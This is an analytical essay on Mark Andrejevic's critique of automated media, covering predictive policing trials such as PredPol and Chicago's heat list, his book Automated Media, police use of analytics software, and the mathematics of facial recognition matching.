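# Mark Andrejevic's critique of automated media and its place in the ADM+S research centre

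## Predictive policing and the origins of the argument, to 2017

Mark Andrejevic, a scholar of media and surveillance, is Professor of Media Studies at Monash University in Melbourne. He is also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre that studies the use of computer systems to make or guide decisions about people. Much of his work criticises automated media, the communication and information technologies in which computer processes shape how people produce, distribute and use information. Critics of these technologies usually point to their errors and biases. Andrejevic also argues that automated systems act before people can deliberate, and so displace the judgement on which politics depends. He developed this argument in a 2017 article on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where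 crime will happen or who will be involved in it.

Andrejevic came to the subject through television. *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* (2004) treated life in front of the cameras as a form of labour. *iSpy* (2007) extended the idea to interactive media, whose users supply data with every click, and *Infoglut* (2013) dealt with having more information than anyone can read. In all three books, he asks what power the watchers gain when people submit to being watched. He held posts at the universities of Iowa and Queensland before Monash, according to his ADM+S staff profile. Monash University records that he led a funded study of public attitudes to the collection of personal information online from 2010 to 2014.

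Andrejevic's (2015) article about drones is the closest forerunner of the 2017 argument. In it, he took the drone as the model for any device that senses at a distance, analyses what it senses and responds automatically. He opened with autonomous weapons, whose designers build the decision to fire into software in advance, so nobody exercises judgement at the moment of firing. He found the same structure in phone apps that infer a user's mood to choose an advertisement.

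### From the panopticon to pre-emption

In the late eighteenth century the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison with lit cells around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see every prisoner without being seen. Since prisoners never know whether anyone is watching, they do best to behave all the time. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of how modern institutions work in general. He called this kind of power "discipline", which works because people who may be watched learn to regulate themselves.

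In *To Preempt a Thief* (2017), Andrejevic explains that discipline depends on people noticing that someone may be watching. This is why shops hang dark plastic domes from the ceiling, and why an empty police car with a mannequin at the wheel slows traffic for a while. People must also be able and willing to adjust their behaviour in response, so a camera does not discipline someone who misses it or does not care about it.

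Andrejevic's argument depends on distinguishing three ways of dealing with an unwanted act such as shoplifting. Deterrence makes potential offenders expect punishment, as when a shop puts up a sign saying that it prosecutes thieves. Prevention changes the conditions that lead to the act, as when a town opens a food bank and fewer people steal food. Pre-emption means intervening just before a predicted act, without addressing its causes, as when software flags a shopper whose movements resemble those of past thieves and a guard walks over before the shopper has pocketed anything. Police and criminologists often use "prevention" for all three, but Andrejevic reserves it for work on causes.

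### The argument of *To Preempt a Thief*

Andrejevic's argument starts from the idea that some people cannot be deterred. Cold War strategy depended on a rational enemy, whereas the war on terror, as Andrejevic reads it, treated its enemy as implacable and irrational. He thinks this picture then spread to ordinary crime. He relies mainly on the television scholar Elayne Rapping, who observed that the suspects on the American reality show *Cops* misbehave in front of a camera crew and seem incapable of reform. The move to ordinary crime is the weakest step in the argument. Television and politicians' remarks can be evidence of a mood, but Andrejevic quotes no police force that bought forecasting software because it had given up on deterrence. PredPol, the firm he discusses most, sold its product as a way to make better use of officers' time.

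If the step holds, surveillance can no longer rely on people's awareness of it. It has to catch the act itself, and because nobody knows beforehand who will act, it has to cover everyone. Andrejevic cites Gus Hunt, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, who said that the agency tries to collect everything and keep it forever. Andrejevic's 2019 book *Automated Media* develops this idea under the names environmentality and framelessness. His policing example is HunchLab, a forecasting program that combined past crimes with census data, the locations of bars, churches and schools, the dates of home games and phases of the moon. It found correlations that nobody had looked for, such as fewer aggravated assaults in Chicago on windy days and more car thefts near schools in Philadelphia. A police department that only wants to know where to send officers doesn't need to explain these correlations.

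No person or committee can read data on this scale, so machines must process them and, eventually, respond to them. This weakens the position of experts and citizens alike. Andrejevic also argues that once a system can forecast a threat, the forecast alone becomes a reason to act at once, which he calls "pure imminence". Drones encourage this because a state that risks none of its own people has fewer reasons not to strike.

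Andrejevic argues that prediction displaces debate about causes. He cites a 2015 interview in which the journalist Amy Goodman asked Senator Barbara Boxer whether the United States should examine what had produced the Islamic State. Boxer answered that she would leave root causes to Goodman and take action herself. For policing, he points to a federal grant for community crime prevention that was replaced in 2004 by one centred on equipment and training. The date complicates his argument, because PredPol reached police departments years later. Forecasting therefore cannot have caused the change, though it may have suited a policy that had already turned away from causes. Andrejevic expects the process to reinforce itself, as untreated causes go on producing crime and the crime justifies more surveillance.

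A case from Santa Cruz, California, fits the argument less well than HunchLab does. An officer reportedly ate his lunch in a car park because it was on his shift's list of predicted locations, saw two women trying to break into cars and arrested them. The story spread widely as proof that software could stop a crime at the last moment. Andrejevic returned to it with Lina Dencik and Emiliano Treré in *From pre-emption to slowness* (2020), which also draws on research with British police. In that article's account, the women were peering into cars, and the officers arrested them on outstanding warrants and for drug possession.

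The other case is Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people whom a computer model had marked as likely to be involved in violence. An officer visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, to warn him that the police were watching. The police were using forecasting for deterrence, which it was supposed to replace. Andrejevic classes the warning as discipline, since it works only on someone who hears it and acts on it.

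### PredPol's model

PredPol grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and its mathematics came from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of others nearby for a time, and burglaries tend to cluster in the same way. Statisticians call such a pattern a self-exciting point process: a random series of events in which each event briefly raises the rate of further ones. PredPol's developers divided a city into cells of 150 by 150 metres. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t as

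λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all earlier crimes in that cell and tᵢ is the time of each one. The term μₙ is the cell's constant background rate. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime sets off on average, and ω fixes how fast the effect fades.

In an invented example, a cell has a background rate of 0.1 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.5 per day. A burglary adds θω, or 0.1, to the rate, which immediately doubles to 0.2. The rate then falls to about 0.14 after two days and 0.103 after a week. If a second burglary happens on day two, the rate jumps again, to about 0.24. On average, each burglary sets off 0.2 more, or one for every five. As long as θ stays below 1, every chain of triggered burglaries eventually ends.

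Early each morning, the program re-estimated these quantities from the previous 365 days of crime reports, ranked the cells and printed the top twenty on a map for the patrols. To separate background crimes from aftershocks, it estimated the probability that each crime had followed from an earlier one, revised μ, θ and ω to fit, and repeated both steps until the values settled.

The formula has no term for the causes of crime or for the effect of police patrols. A cell may have a high μ because of a dark alley, broken locks, poverty, or neighbours who report everything, and the formula would be the same in each case. PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham once told a reporter that crime is in a sense "just a physical process". Andrejevic focuses on this remark because a physical process such as an earthquake has no reasons and nobody can argue with it.

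That part of his description is accurate. It is less clear that the software displaced anything, because the Los Angeles crime analysts it competed against also placed boxes on clusters of recent crimes without any theory of why the crimes occurred there. PredPol also did not need total surveillance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of rated crime programmes, lists its inputs as the date, time, location and type of each crime. Andrejevic grants that forecasting systems relied largely on crime records, but he bases his argument on a tendency to take in more data, which HunchLab supports and PredPol does not.

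### The Los Angeles trial and the paradox of pre-empted crime

In 2017, Andrejevic reported the developers' claim that patrols guided by their forecasts reduced crime by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes a week in each police division, compared with about two a week when human analysts chose the locations. In 2020, he and his co-authors objected that the findings were correlational and that no one can show that a crime was both accurately predicted and prevented. If a patrol arrives and no burglary follows, the patrol may have prevented it or the forecast may have been wrong.

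The second objection cannot be answered for any single burglary, but it does not carry over to hundreds of days. With a comparison group, a drug trial can show fewer heart attacks without identifying the patients who were spared one, and the policing trial had such a group. On each of 510 days between 2011 and 2013, in three Los Angeles divisions, an analyst and the algorithm each drew up a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds.

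Mohler and colleagues also measured accuracy by scoring maps that were never used. In the Southwest division, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the algorithm's unused boxes and 2.1 percent inside the analyst's. Accuracy can therefore be measured separately from effect, and the alleged paradox shows only that a better experiment is needed.

The objection about correlation is a good one, however. The 7.4 percent comes from a regression of each day's crime on the minutes officers spent inside the boxes, with zero minutes as the baseline, not from a comparison of algorithm days with analyst days. Nobody assigned those minutes at random. Officers visited boxes when they had time to spare, and Mohler and colleagues themselves infer that incoming calls determined how much spare time they had. Busy days have more crime and leave officers less free time, so days with more patrol minutes would have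 less crime even if the patrols had no effect.

The evidence that the algorithm outperformed analysts is weaker still. The estimated reduction was 0.98 crimes per 1,000 patrol minutes on algorithm days and 0.47 on analyst days, and the analysts' figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two, 0.51, has a standard error of about 0.67, so it too could easily be chance. The crime counts were also similar. In the Foothill division, officers used each kind of map on 62 days, and there were 346 crimes with the algorithm and 347 with the analyst. North Hollywood had about 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The published totals for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they can't be compared directly. CrimeSolutions nevertheless presents the 7.4 percent as a gain over analysts and rates the programme "Promising".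 Two of the paper's authors had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its board of advisors.

So the trial gives good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did, but very little evidence that it reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues attribute the effect they believe they found to deterrence, in which a would-be thief sees a patrol car and holds off. On that account, predictive policing relies on people who notice the police and adjust their behaviour, whereas Andrejevic's opening premise is that it is needed because such people are absent. Mohler and colleagues add that this short-term work differs from fixing the root causes of crime and does not replace it, but Andrejevic worries that in practice it will.

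### What became of PredPol and the Chicago list

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Two years later the news organisation The Markup tested its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and explained the method in *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). The reporters avoided the supposed paradox by excluding every box that an officer had visited. Of the 23,631 remaining predictions, all from 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate under half a percent. That rate makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because Geolitica issued about 80 boxes a day in a city that reported 336 crimes of the predicted kinds in ten months. Even if each crime had fallen in exactly one box, the success rate would have been only about 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of those crimes that the boxes correctly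 predicted, which was still low at 34 of 336.

More important for Andrejevic's argument, the police made almost no use of the forecasts and were slow to give up their own judgement. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) reports that Plainfield officials said they never used the software to direct patrols. None of the 37 other departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted from a prediction. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, said officers there routinely questioned the method and thought their own experience worked just as well. Los Angeles ended its contract, and in 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. Its engineers went to SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018 and said it did not want Geolitica's prediction code.

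Chicago's list had more visible consequences. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, which named 426 people in March 2013. The model estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing someone, by counting their arrests alongside people who later became homicide victims or alongside associates of those people. Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on the list. Listed people were no less likely to be shot than a matched group of unlisted people. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that estimate rests on nine arrests against five in the matched group. The police department attributed the difference to detectives searching the list for suspects after a shooting.

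District commanders received names with almost no advice on what to do with them, so most told their officers to contact the people listed. This is close to what Andrejevic feared, because a forecast of who was in danger led to more policing, while only one district organised an offer of help. Speed explains little of this outcome, though. Saunders and colleagues observed district presentations at command meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

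The later versions support Andrejevic's point about expansion. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department held scores for 399,412 people by July 2018, because it scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they were convicted. The scores guided referrals to social services, but they could also help to single people out for tougher prosecution. One commander believed that about 95 percent of those scored were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed 16 percent as members. Yet the system had little to do with pure imminence, since each score was a prediction for the next 18 months and the department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. The department shut the system down on 1 November 2019.

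Neither history shows machines acting too fast for people to deliberate, and Andrejevic's 2017 article had largely accepted the programs' "apparent success". His claim that forecasting crowds out work on the causes of crime holds up better, since this largely happened in Chicago, but forecasting need not have that effect. The Markup reports that researchers in Newark, New Jersey, matched crime records to land use, found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots, and shared the result beyond the police. A housing organisation used it to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green space. The Newark forecasts were also statistical, but they led to prevention in Andrejevic's sense because people outside policing saw them.

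## The argument of Automated Media, 2019

In 2019 Andrejevic extended his account of predictive policing to news feeds, classrooms, shops and cities. He introduced the main terms in a short article, *Automating Surveillance* (2019), and worked them into a longer argument in a book, *Automated Media* (2020), which came out in 2019 despite its copyright date. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networked devices and platforms collect more data than people can read, so machines have to process it, and automated processing leads in turn to automated response.
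2. Systems built this way act instead of explaining, work on people's surroundings and not on their reasons, and have no built-in limit on what they collect.
3. Before machines can take over communication and evaluation, people have to break both into standard pieces, and in doing so they lose practice in them.
4. Judgement requires a limited point of view, because only someone who cannot see everything has to decide what matters and ask how things look to others.
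5. The search for complete data treats this limit as a defect and tries to remove it.
6. Politics depends on judgement.

Andrejevic argues that a society becomes less capable of politics as it hands more of its decisions to automated media. He calls the tendencies that lead to this the "bias of automation". The phrase is distinct from "automation bias", the psychologists' term for trusting machines too much.

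### The cascading logic of automation

Andrejevic calls the first premise the "cascading logic of automation". A city that puts sensors in its streets soon has more readings than its staff can look at, so it buys software to sort them. Once the software finds patterns, waiting for an official to act on each one seems like a needless delay. Andrejevic sees a precedent in the history James Beniger described, in which industrial firms built communication systems because their factories made goods faster than anyone could distribute them. Now detailed data about consumers flows back to factories and advertisers, which speeds up production and advertising again.

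Svensson (2020), a media scholar at Malmö University who reviewed the book, finds the cascade metaphor somewhat deterministic. He sees no reason why automated collection and processing must end in automated decisions. The metaphor reminds him of the anti-drug campaigns of his schooldays, which warned that one puff of marijuana led to heroin.

He is right about the second step, though the first is hard to dispute. Nobody can read a billion sensor readings, so an owner who wants to use them needs a machine. But processing shrinks the data. PredPol turned a year of crime reports into a map of twenty boxes, which an officer could read in a minute and choose to ignore. The volume of data therefore can't explain why the response should be automatic too. There must be another reason, such as speed or cost. In online advertising the reason is speed, because a web page loads too quickly for a person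 to choose the advertisement. A parole board has less reason to automate its decisions, since they can wait a week, although a board with too many cases may want to save its members' time.

Svensson also has counter-evidence from newsrooms. He found that negotiation and deliberation were central to automating tasks that journalists used to do, and he cites two further studies of journalism in which people remain the main actors. He concedes that journalism may be unusual. His evidence also concerns how newsrooms adopt automation, and editors may argue for months over a program that then runs unsupervised. Still, it shows people deciding how far the cascade should go, which the metaphor leaves out.

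### Operationalism, environmentality and framelessness

"Operationalism" is Andrejevic's term for the tendency of automated systems to trigger actions instead of giving explanations or warnings. In *A Response to Jill Walker Rettberg*, a reply to a critical reviewer, Andrejevic (2020) gives the example of software that reads shoppers' faces, assigns each an emotional state and picks an advertisement to match. The label may be wrong about what the shopper feels, but the advertiser has no reason to care as long as people with that label buy more after seeing that advertisement. The system's predictions about who buys still have to be accurate.

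Environmentality means governing people by altering their surroundings, without trying to change how they think. Andrejevic takes the term from Foucault's late lectures by way of Jennifer Gabrys, who applied it to smart cities. A speed camera works only on drivers who fear a fine, whereas networked self-driving cars keep to the limit whatever their passengers think of it. This kind of control is older than automation, since a speed bump also slows drivers who have no respect for the law. Automation adds surroundings that record how people behave and adjust themselves in response.

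Andrejevic uses the term "framelessness" for the aim of collecting everything without first deciding what is relevant. He uses the word in three related senses. Data miners hope to find correlations that nobody expected, so they have no grounds for leaving anything out in advance. For the same reason, devices keep gaining new sensors for mood or the body. Monitoring also has no natural boundary in space, since a phone goes home with its owner, whereas a factory supervisor's view ended at the factory gate. The book illustrates the idea with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map that grows as large as the land it depicts and is useless because it leaves nothing out.

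Andrejevic thinks framelessness is impossible. Svensson, who finds this part of the book illuminating, explains that a system settling every possible case in advance would have to either store an infinite amount of data or exclude some that might turn out to matter, and excluding any data means choosing a frame.

The article groups these three terms as the features of automated surveillance. According to Svensson, *Automated Media* itself lists pre-emption, operationalism and environmentality, while the publisher's description of the book has framelessness in place of environmentality. The difference matters little because the terms overlap, and a network of self-driving cars would be an example of at least two of them.

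### Social de-skilling

Andrejevic begins his account of how machines take over mental work with the history of factories. Early manufacturers paid home workers by the piece because nobody could check their hours. Factories brought workers under one roof, where supervisors could watch them and employers could pay by the hour. Managers then studied the work, divided it into separate movements and prescribed each one. By the time a machine replaced the worker, the job had lost most of its skill and social side, and only a fixed routine was left to copy.

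He argues that communication and evaluation are undergoing a similar change, which he calls "social de-skilling". His example is the course software that many universities use to link to readings, set quizzes and calculate grades. A lecturer who reads an essay can respond to an odd but promising idea that no marking scheme covers. The software works best with answers that fit a fixed form, so lecturers have an incentive to set questions with such answers and to enter marks in separate boxes. Each step also produces more data about students. Plagiarism detection already relies on algorithms to sort students' work, and Andrejevic expects grading and teaching to follow. Application forms for jobs and colleges similarly put people's lives into a form that can be sorted automatically. He worries that whatever connected the separate pieces, such as a teacher's sense of a student's work as a whole,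 will be lost because it doesn't fit in any of the boxes.

The comparison explains well why automation can look harmless when it arrives. If a lecturer is already only adding up quiz scores, a program may as well do it. The comparison is less effective at showing that automation is to blame. Universities gave multiple-choice exams long before they had course software, mainly to mark large classes cheaply. Andrejevic can answer that standardisation comes first in his account too, but then large classes and tight budgets cause much of the damage. Researchers could also test the claim that people lose practice, for instance by comparing how lecturers mark essays before and after years of using the software. Svensson's criticism that the book needs more empirical backing is fair here. He adds that automation also creates new, hybrid forms of social life, which an account of loss alone would miss.

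### Kurzweil's father and the subject

The book opens with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google who hopes to live until he can upload his mind to a machine. Kurzweil has been collecting records of his dead father to recreate him as an AI, which he says would be "more like my father than my father would be".

Andrejevic starts here because he sees Kurzweil as an extreme case of an ordinary way of thinking, also found among marketers who claim to know what customers want better than the customers do. Both ideas rest on the assumption that a person is a consistent set of traits and preferences, which enough data would reveal. Drawing on psychoanalysis, and especially on the philosopher Alenka Zupančič, Andrejevic thinks this misunderstands what a person is. He uses the word "subject" for a person understood as having desires, an unconscious and inner conflicts, and so never fully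 predictable or known to themselves. A father might want his son to succeed and resent him when he does, without understanding why. A copy without such conflicts would be more coherent than the man was, but it would not be a subject, because the conflicts were part of what made him one.

An engineer could reply by building a copy that contradicts itself, and one trained on the father's letters would probably do so anyway. Andrejevic could answer that the father's contradictions came from wishes he couldn't admit to, while the copy would repeat the contradictions without having the wishes. Data about the copy's behaviour couldn't settle this disagreement, so this part of the argument will persuade few readers who reject psychoanalysis. But his political argument requires only the weaker claim that people often discover what they want by arguing with others, and that a system that infers their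 wishes from past behaviour will miss the ones they have yet to form.

The book's examples of machine ability are chess, Go and some computer games. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument doesn't depend on AI's earlier limits, because Andrejevic asks whether the machine wants to win, and he thinks that inventing chess and enjoying it say more about intelligence than playing it well. In a blog post, *Springs of Action* (2020), he credits the point to the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who discussed machine learning with Alan Turing on the BBC. Braithwaite held that a machine able to shift its attention from one thing to another, as people do, would seem to need something like a set of appetites. On that view, desire is one more thing for engineers to build. Andrejevic's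 argument requires that they cannot build it, or at least have not built it, and a machine's skill at mathematics doesn't show whether either is true.

### Judgement and the search for complete data

Andrejevic takes his idea of judgement from Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt. According to a Finnish reading group's review, *Subjektin katoamisen uhkakuvat* by Tolonen, Haara and colleagues, he regards seeing things from other people's point of view as a basic condition of political deliberation. He therefore doesn't accept the popular explanation that social media divide people by showing them only what they already believe. He doubts that people online see a narrower range of material than before, and he thinks a wide range wouldn't help anyone who has no wish to understand the other side. Commercial platforms do little to encourage that wish, since they treat users as consumers or as brands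 with opinions to sell.

Andrejevic objects to the ideal of completeness itself because he considers a limited point of view a condition of judgement. When a council decides whether to close a street to cars, for example, residents want quiet, shopkeepers fear losing customers, and bus drivers know where the traffic will go instead. Since nobody sees the whole, each has to listen to the others, and the council has to decide which considerations matter most. A being that saw the street from everywhere at once would have no position from which one thing mattered more than another. Trying to replace partial views with complete data therefore means trying to remove what makes judgement possible.

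However, the argument confuses a lack of information with having a standpoint, from which some things matter more than others. Better sensors reduce only the lack of information. If the council knew exactly how many cars would move to the next street, it would still have to weigh the residents' quiet against the shopkeepers' income, though it would probably do so better. There is a real danger that councillors will think the traffic figures settle the decision, but a council could collect a great deal of data without making that mistake.

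Longo (2025), in *Algorithmically mediated judgment*, also starts from Arendt but rejects what he describes as the common view that algorithms undermine or eliminate human judgement. He argues that they mediate it by helping to shape the relations between people and the world in which judgements form. His case is TikTok content about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). As the platform's algorithm amplifies these videos, they become part of how viewers understand themselves and how the public discusses the condition. Longo finds that algorithms are both productive and disruptive in this process.

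This is a good answer to the claim that recommendation algorithms do people's thinking for them. A viewer who wonders whether she has ADHD is still judging, even if an algorithm chose what made her wonder. The answer has less force where the system itself makes the decision. If a program rejects a job application before anyone reads it, neither the applicant nor the recruiter makes a judgement that the program could mediate. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), another article based on Arendt, comes closer to Andrejevic's worry. It contrasts algorithmic decisions with practices in which people meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide together, sometimes bringing about something new.

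### Why correcting biased data may not help

Andrejevic argues that criticism of biased algorithms can strengthen the demand for monitoring. When critics show that a system is unfair because its data are incomplete or inaccurate, its owners can agree and promise to collect better data.

Suppose a parole board uses a program trained on records of rearrest. In each of two districts, 40 of every 100 people released commit another offence within a year. Police patrol the first district heavily and catch half of these reoffenders, but they catch only a quarter in the second. The records therefore show 20 rearrests in the first district and 10 in the second, so the program rates people from the first as twice as dangerous, although they reoffend at the same rate. When critics point this out, the developers add employment records, phone locations and reports from family members to estimate the offences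 that the police missed. This makes the scores fairer but puts everyone on parole under closer surveillance.

Correcting bias doesn't have to mean collecting more data, although it can feed surveillance in this way, and firms that sell data have every reason to prefer that solution. The developers could instead remove information, such as arrests for minor offences, which depend heavily on where the police patrol. The board could also stop using the program. Andrejevic has a partial answer, because anyone checking whether the removal worked needs to know where people live and what became of them. But an auditor can collect such data once, for a stated purpose, and then delete it, which is the opposite of framelessness.

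Another part of his argument holds even if the developers succeed completely and the program gives both groups the correct figure of 40 percent. The board must still decide whether a 40 percent chance of another offence justifies keeping someone in prison, and it can't settle that with more data about the prisoner. If the program releases everyone below a fixed score, whoever set that score has decided every prisoner's case before any of them could speak. An official whom the prisoners never meet has then made the judgement, although a reader might take premise 5 to mean that judgement disappears in such a case.

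Confusion about the two meanings of bias led to the sharpest dispute over the book. Matthews (2022), in *Review of Mark Andrejevic*, recounts that Rettberg (2020), in her *Book Review*, faulted Andrejevic for neglecting the large literature on algorithmic discrimination. Andrejevic replied that he was writing about bias in a sense taken from the communication theorist Harold Innis, who held that the choice of a medium favours certain social tendencies. Markets, Andrejevic explained, are biased towards what people can measure in money, whether or not they also discriminate against anyone. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because his argument about correcting data concerns discrimination, and the literature on algorithmic discrimination shows what happens when people try to correct it. Andrejevic agreed that there was room to develop the connection.

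### Acting as if surveillance could be perfect

Rettberg also accused the book of overlooking that total knowledge is a fantasy. Andrejevic's defence is convincing, since he could quote his own statement that many of the tendencies he describes "head in logically impossible directions". He had made the same point at the end of *Automating Surveillance*, where he wrote that nobody will perfect automated surveillance. The danger, he argued, is that people will act as though they could, building ever larger sensor networks and letting automated decisions displace political ones.

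This also answers part of Svensson's criticism. Svensson got the impression that automated systems always work perfectly and that people can do nothing about them. On Andrejevic's account, the systems don't need to work to be adopted. A shop that believes in emotion detection will install the cameras even if the software misreads emotions, and will treat each failure as a reason to install more.

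But the reply turns the argument into a claim about what institutions believe and do, and the book offers little evidence about either. Some institutions don't behave as it predicts. Plainfield's officials, for example, said they didn't use their crime forecasts. Svensson couldn't tell whether the book was a warning about the future or a description of the present, and the talk of tendencies makes this hard to settle. If every limited system counts as a step towards a total one, it is unclear what would count against the claim. Andrejevic would need to say which systems he expects to keep growing, and how fast.

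The reply also leaves open what drives the tendency. Tolonen and colleagues complain that the book easily makes technology look like an independent force that shapes society without constraint, and that it leaves readers feeling powerless. Near the end, Andrejevic suggests that changing the media environment would probably take some sort of catastrophe. The reviewers wanted to hear how residents or city planners might limit the sensors in a street. They also ask whether the problem lies in the technology or in how people use it.

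Andrejevic gives some support to both answers. He attributes the bias to the choice to automate in a particular social context, but in a passage Matthews quotes, he also insists that the machines will follow the priorities of "those who own and control the automated infrastructure". If ownership is the main cause, public control could change a great deal. Chicago's heat list is a reason to doubt that it would, because a public police force ran the list and still let it grow enormously.

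## Tests in police work and facial recognition, 2020 to 2022

Andrejevic wrote little in *Automated Media* about the people who work with automated systems every day. He gave them more attention in *From pre-emption to slowness* (2020), an article with Lina Dencik and Emiliano Treré that compares the theory of pre-emption with two cases from British policing.

### Police officers and their software

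In 2012 a social media team began work at the National Domestic Extremism and Disorder Intelligence Unit, part of the counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police. Before and during a protest or similar event, the team collected posts and searched them for words that might signal a threat. It also estimated how many people would come, where they would gather and what mood they were in. Analysts then combined the results with police databases and reports from human sources.

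Avon and Somerset police, in south-west England, first piloted Qlik Sense, commercial software that turns data into charts and maps, in 2016. The force later used it to run more than 30 applications, which mapped crime by neighbourhood, assessed the risk offenders posed and tracked staff performance. Some drew on outside data such as weather models. The force used the resulting profiles to allocate resources and decide how to manage its highest-risk offenders. The software appealed to managers partly because they hoped analytics would maintain performance despite budget cuts.

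Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré relied on documents and on interviews with senior managers and frontline staff, all from two earlier research projects. Such interviews are good evidence of how police officers explain their use of software, but weaker evidence of what they do with it. The article gives no figures on how often anyone overruled a model.

The people interviewed insisted that they still made the decisions. One officer in Avon and Somerset said the software became much more effective once colleagues accepted that it "wasn't the be-all-and-end-all but a tool". A manager described the national unit's social media analysis as "one tool in the tool-box". Others said the model made mistakes and couldn't take in complicated intelligence, so a professional had to be able to disagree with it.

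But the way Avon and Somerset organised the work made it harder for officers to disagree with the software. The force sent analyses to its teams around the clock, so the software strongly influenced which people and places officers considered at all. Officers who acted against the model had to record and explain their decision. Managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers, held them personally responsible, and trained staff to enter information in a form that suited the model.

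Suppose the model rates a man as low risk, but an officer who knows him has heard that he is drinking again and wants to visit him. She has to write down why, and if the visit was a waste of time, her explanation is on file. A colleague who follows the score doesn't have to explain anything. If the score is wrong because an earlier report was incomplete, managers can find out who filed that report. Andrejevic and his co-authors use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame when an automated system fails.

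This is why they distrust the "human in the loop", a person who decides whether to act on an automated system's output. Police forces present this person as a safeguard. The article concludes that the arrangement can make a system look legitimate without providing a check on it. The force can say that a professional made every decision, even though that professional had good reasons to agree with the model and may take the blame for its failures. The authors also expect the safeguard to weaken over time, because officers who have always worked with scores will have little independent experience to judge them by.

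The interviews support only part of this conclusion. They show that officers had reasons to defer to the model, but not that they did. Having to explain departures can also improve judgement, as it may when doctors record why they departed from a guideline, and the force could use the records to check whether officers or the model had been right more often. Much depends on whether officers must also give reasons for agreeing with the model, and on whether anyone reads the explanations. If officers departed from the model less and less over the years, even in cases where it was wrong, that would be strong evidence for the conclusion.

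### What "slowness" means

The authors set "slowness", by which they mean the time people need to reflect, argue and change course, against pre-emption. They think pre-emption, taken to its limit, aims at a world where nothing unexpected happens because someone has already dealt with every risk. They illustrate this with Arthur C. Clarke's story about monks who use a computer to list all the names of God. When the list is complete, the stars go out. By their definition of slowness, all politics is slow, however hectic it looks, so they don't ask for a general slowdown. They accept that fast technology can serve slow purposes, and they warn that extra time alone does not reduce material inequality.

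The idea is clearer as a diagnosis than as advice. The paper's examples of resistance come from digital activism and the slow media movement, and it doesn't say what a slower Avon and Somerset police would look like. It also moves too easily from police discretion to democratic deliberation. An officer who overrules a score because of a hunch is using her judgement, but the public has no more say in her hunch than in the score, and hunches can be prejudiced as well.

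The article departs from *Automated Media* (2019) more than its authors acknowledge. They still describe a cascade from automated collection to automated response, but in both British cases the response was not automated. People decided how far automation should go, as Svensson had found in newsrooms. The danger in *Automated Media* is that machines tend to act before anyone can judge, whereas officers in Avon and Somerset still made judgements, but in conditions that discouraged them from disagreeing. A system does not have to be fast to have this effect. It can also depend on discipline, which pre-emption was supposed to replace, because officers who know that managers track their data entries have good reason to watch themselves.

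### How facial recognition works

*Facial Recognition* (2022), which Andrejevic wrote with his Monash colleague Neil Selwyn, is about a technology closer to the 2019 model, because a camera can recognise someone and open a gate without anyone looking at the picture. According to Girginova's (2024) review, the book draws on interviews and textual analysis. It starts in Palo Alto in the 1960s, where Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues laid a grid over an image, marked each cell 1 if full and 0 if empty, and computed a score to compare with those of other images.

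Current systems also compare numbers. A program finds the face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It has learned from large collections of photographs which numbers best tell people apart. To compare two templates, a and b, it can calculate the distance between them:

d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Real templates are long, but three numbers are enough for an example. If the stored template is (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) and a new photograph gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.4), the distance between them is about 0.14. A stranger whose template is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) is about 0.85 away from the stored template. With a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts the new photograph and rejects the stranger. Bad light or an ageing face can push the right person's distance over the threshold, and a lookalike's distance can fall under it. A match is therefore only probable, and whoever sets the threshold has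 to trade one kind of error against the other.

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single template to check that people are who they say they are, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a database to find out who someone is. The difference matters for accuracy as well as for surveillance. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of unlocking a stolen phone. When a shop compares every customer with a watchlist of N people, the probability of a false match for each innocent customer is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the error rate for one comparison. With 1,000 people on the list, that is about one chance in 100, so a shop with 5,000 customers a day would get about 50 false alerts daily.

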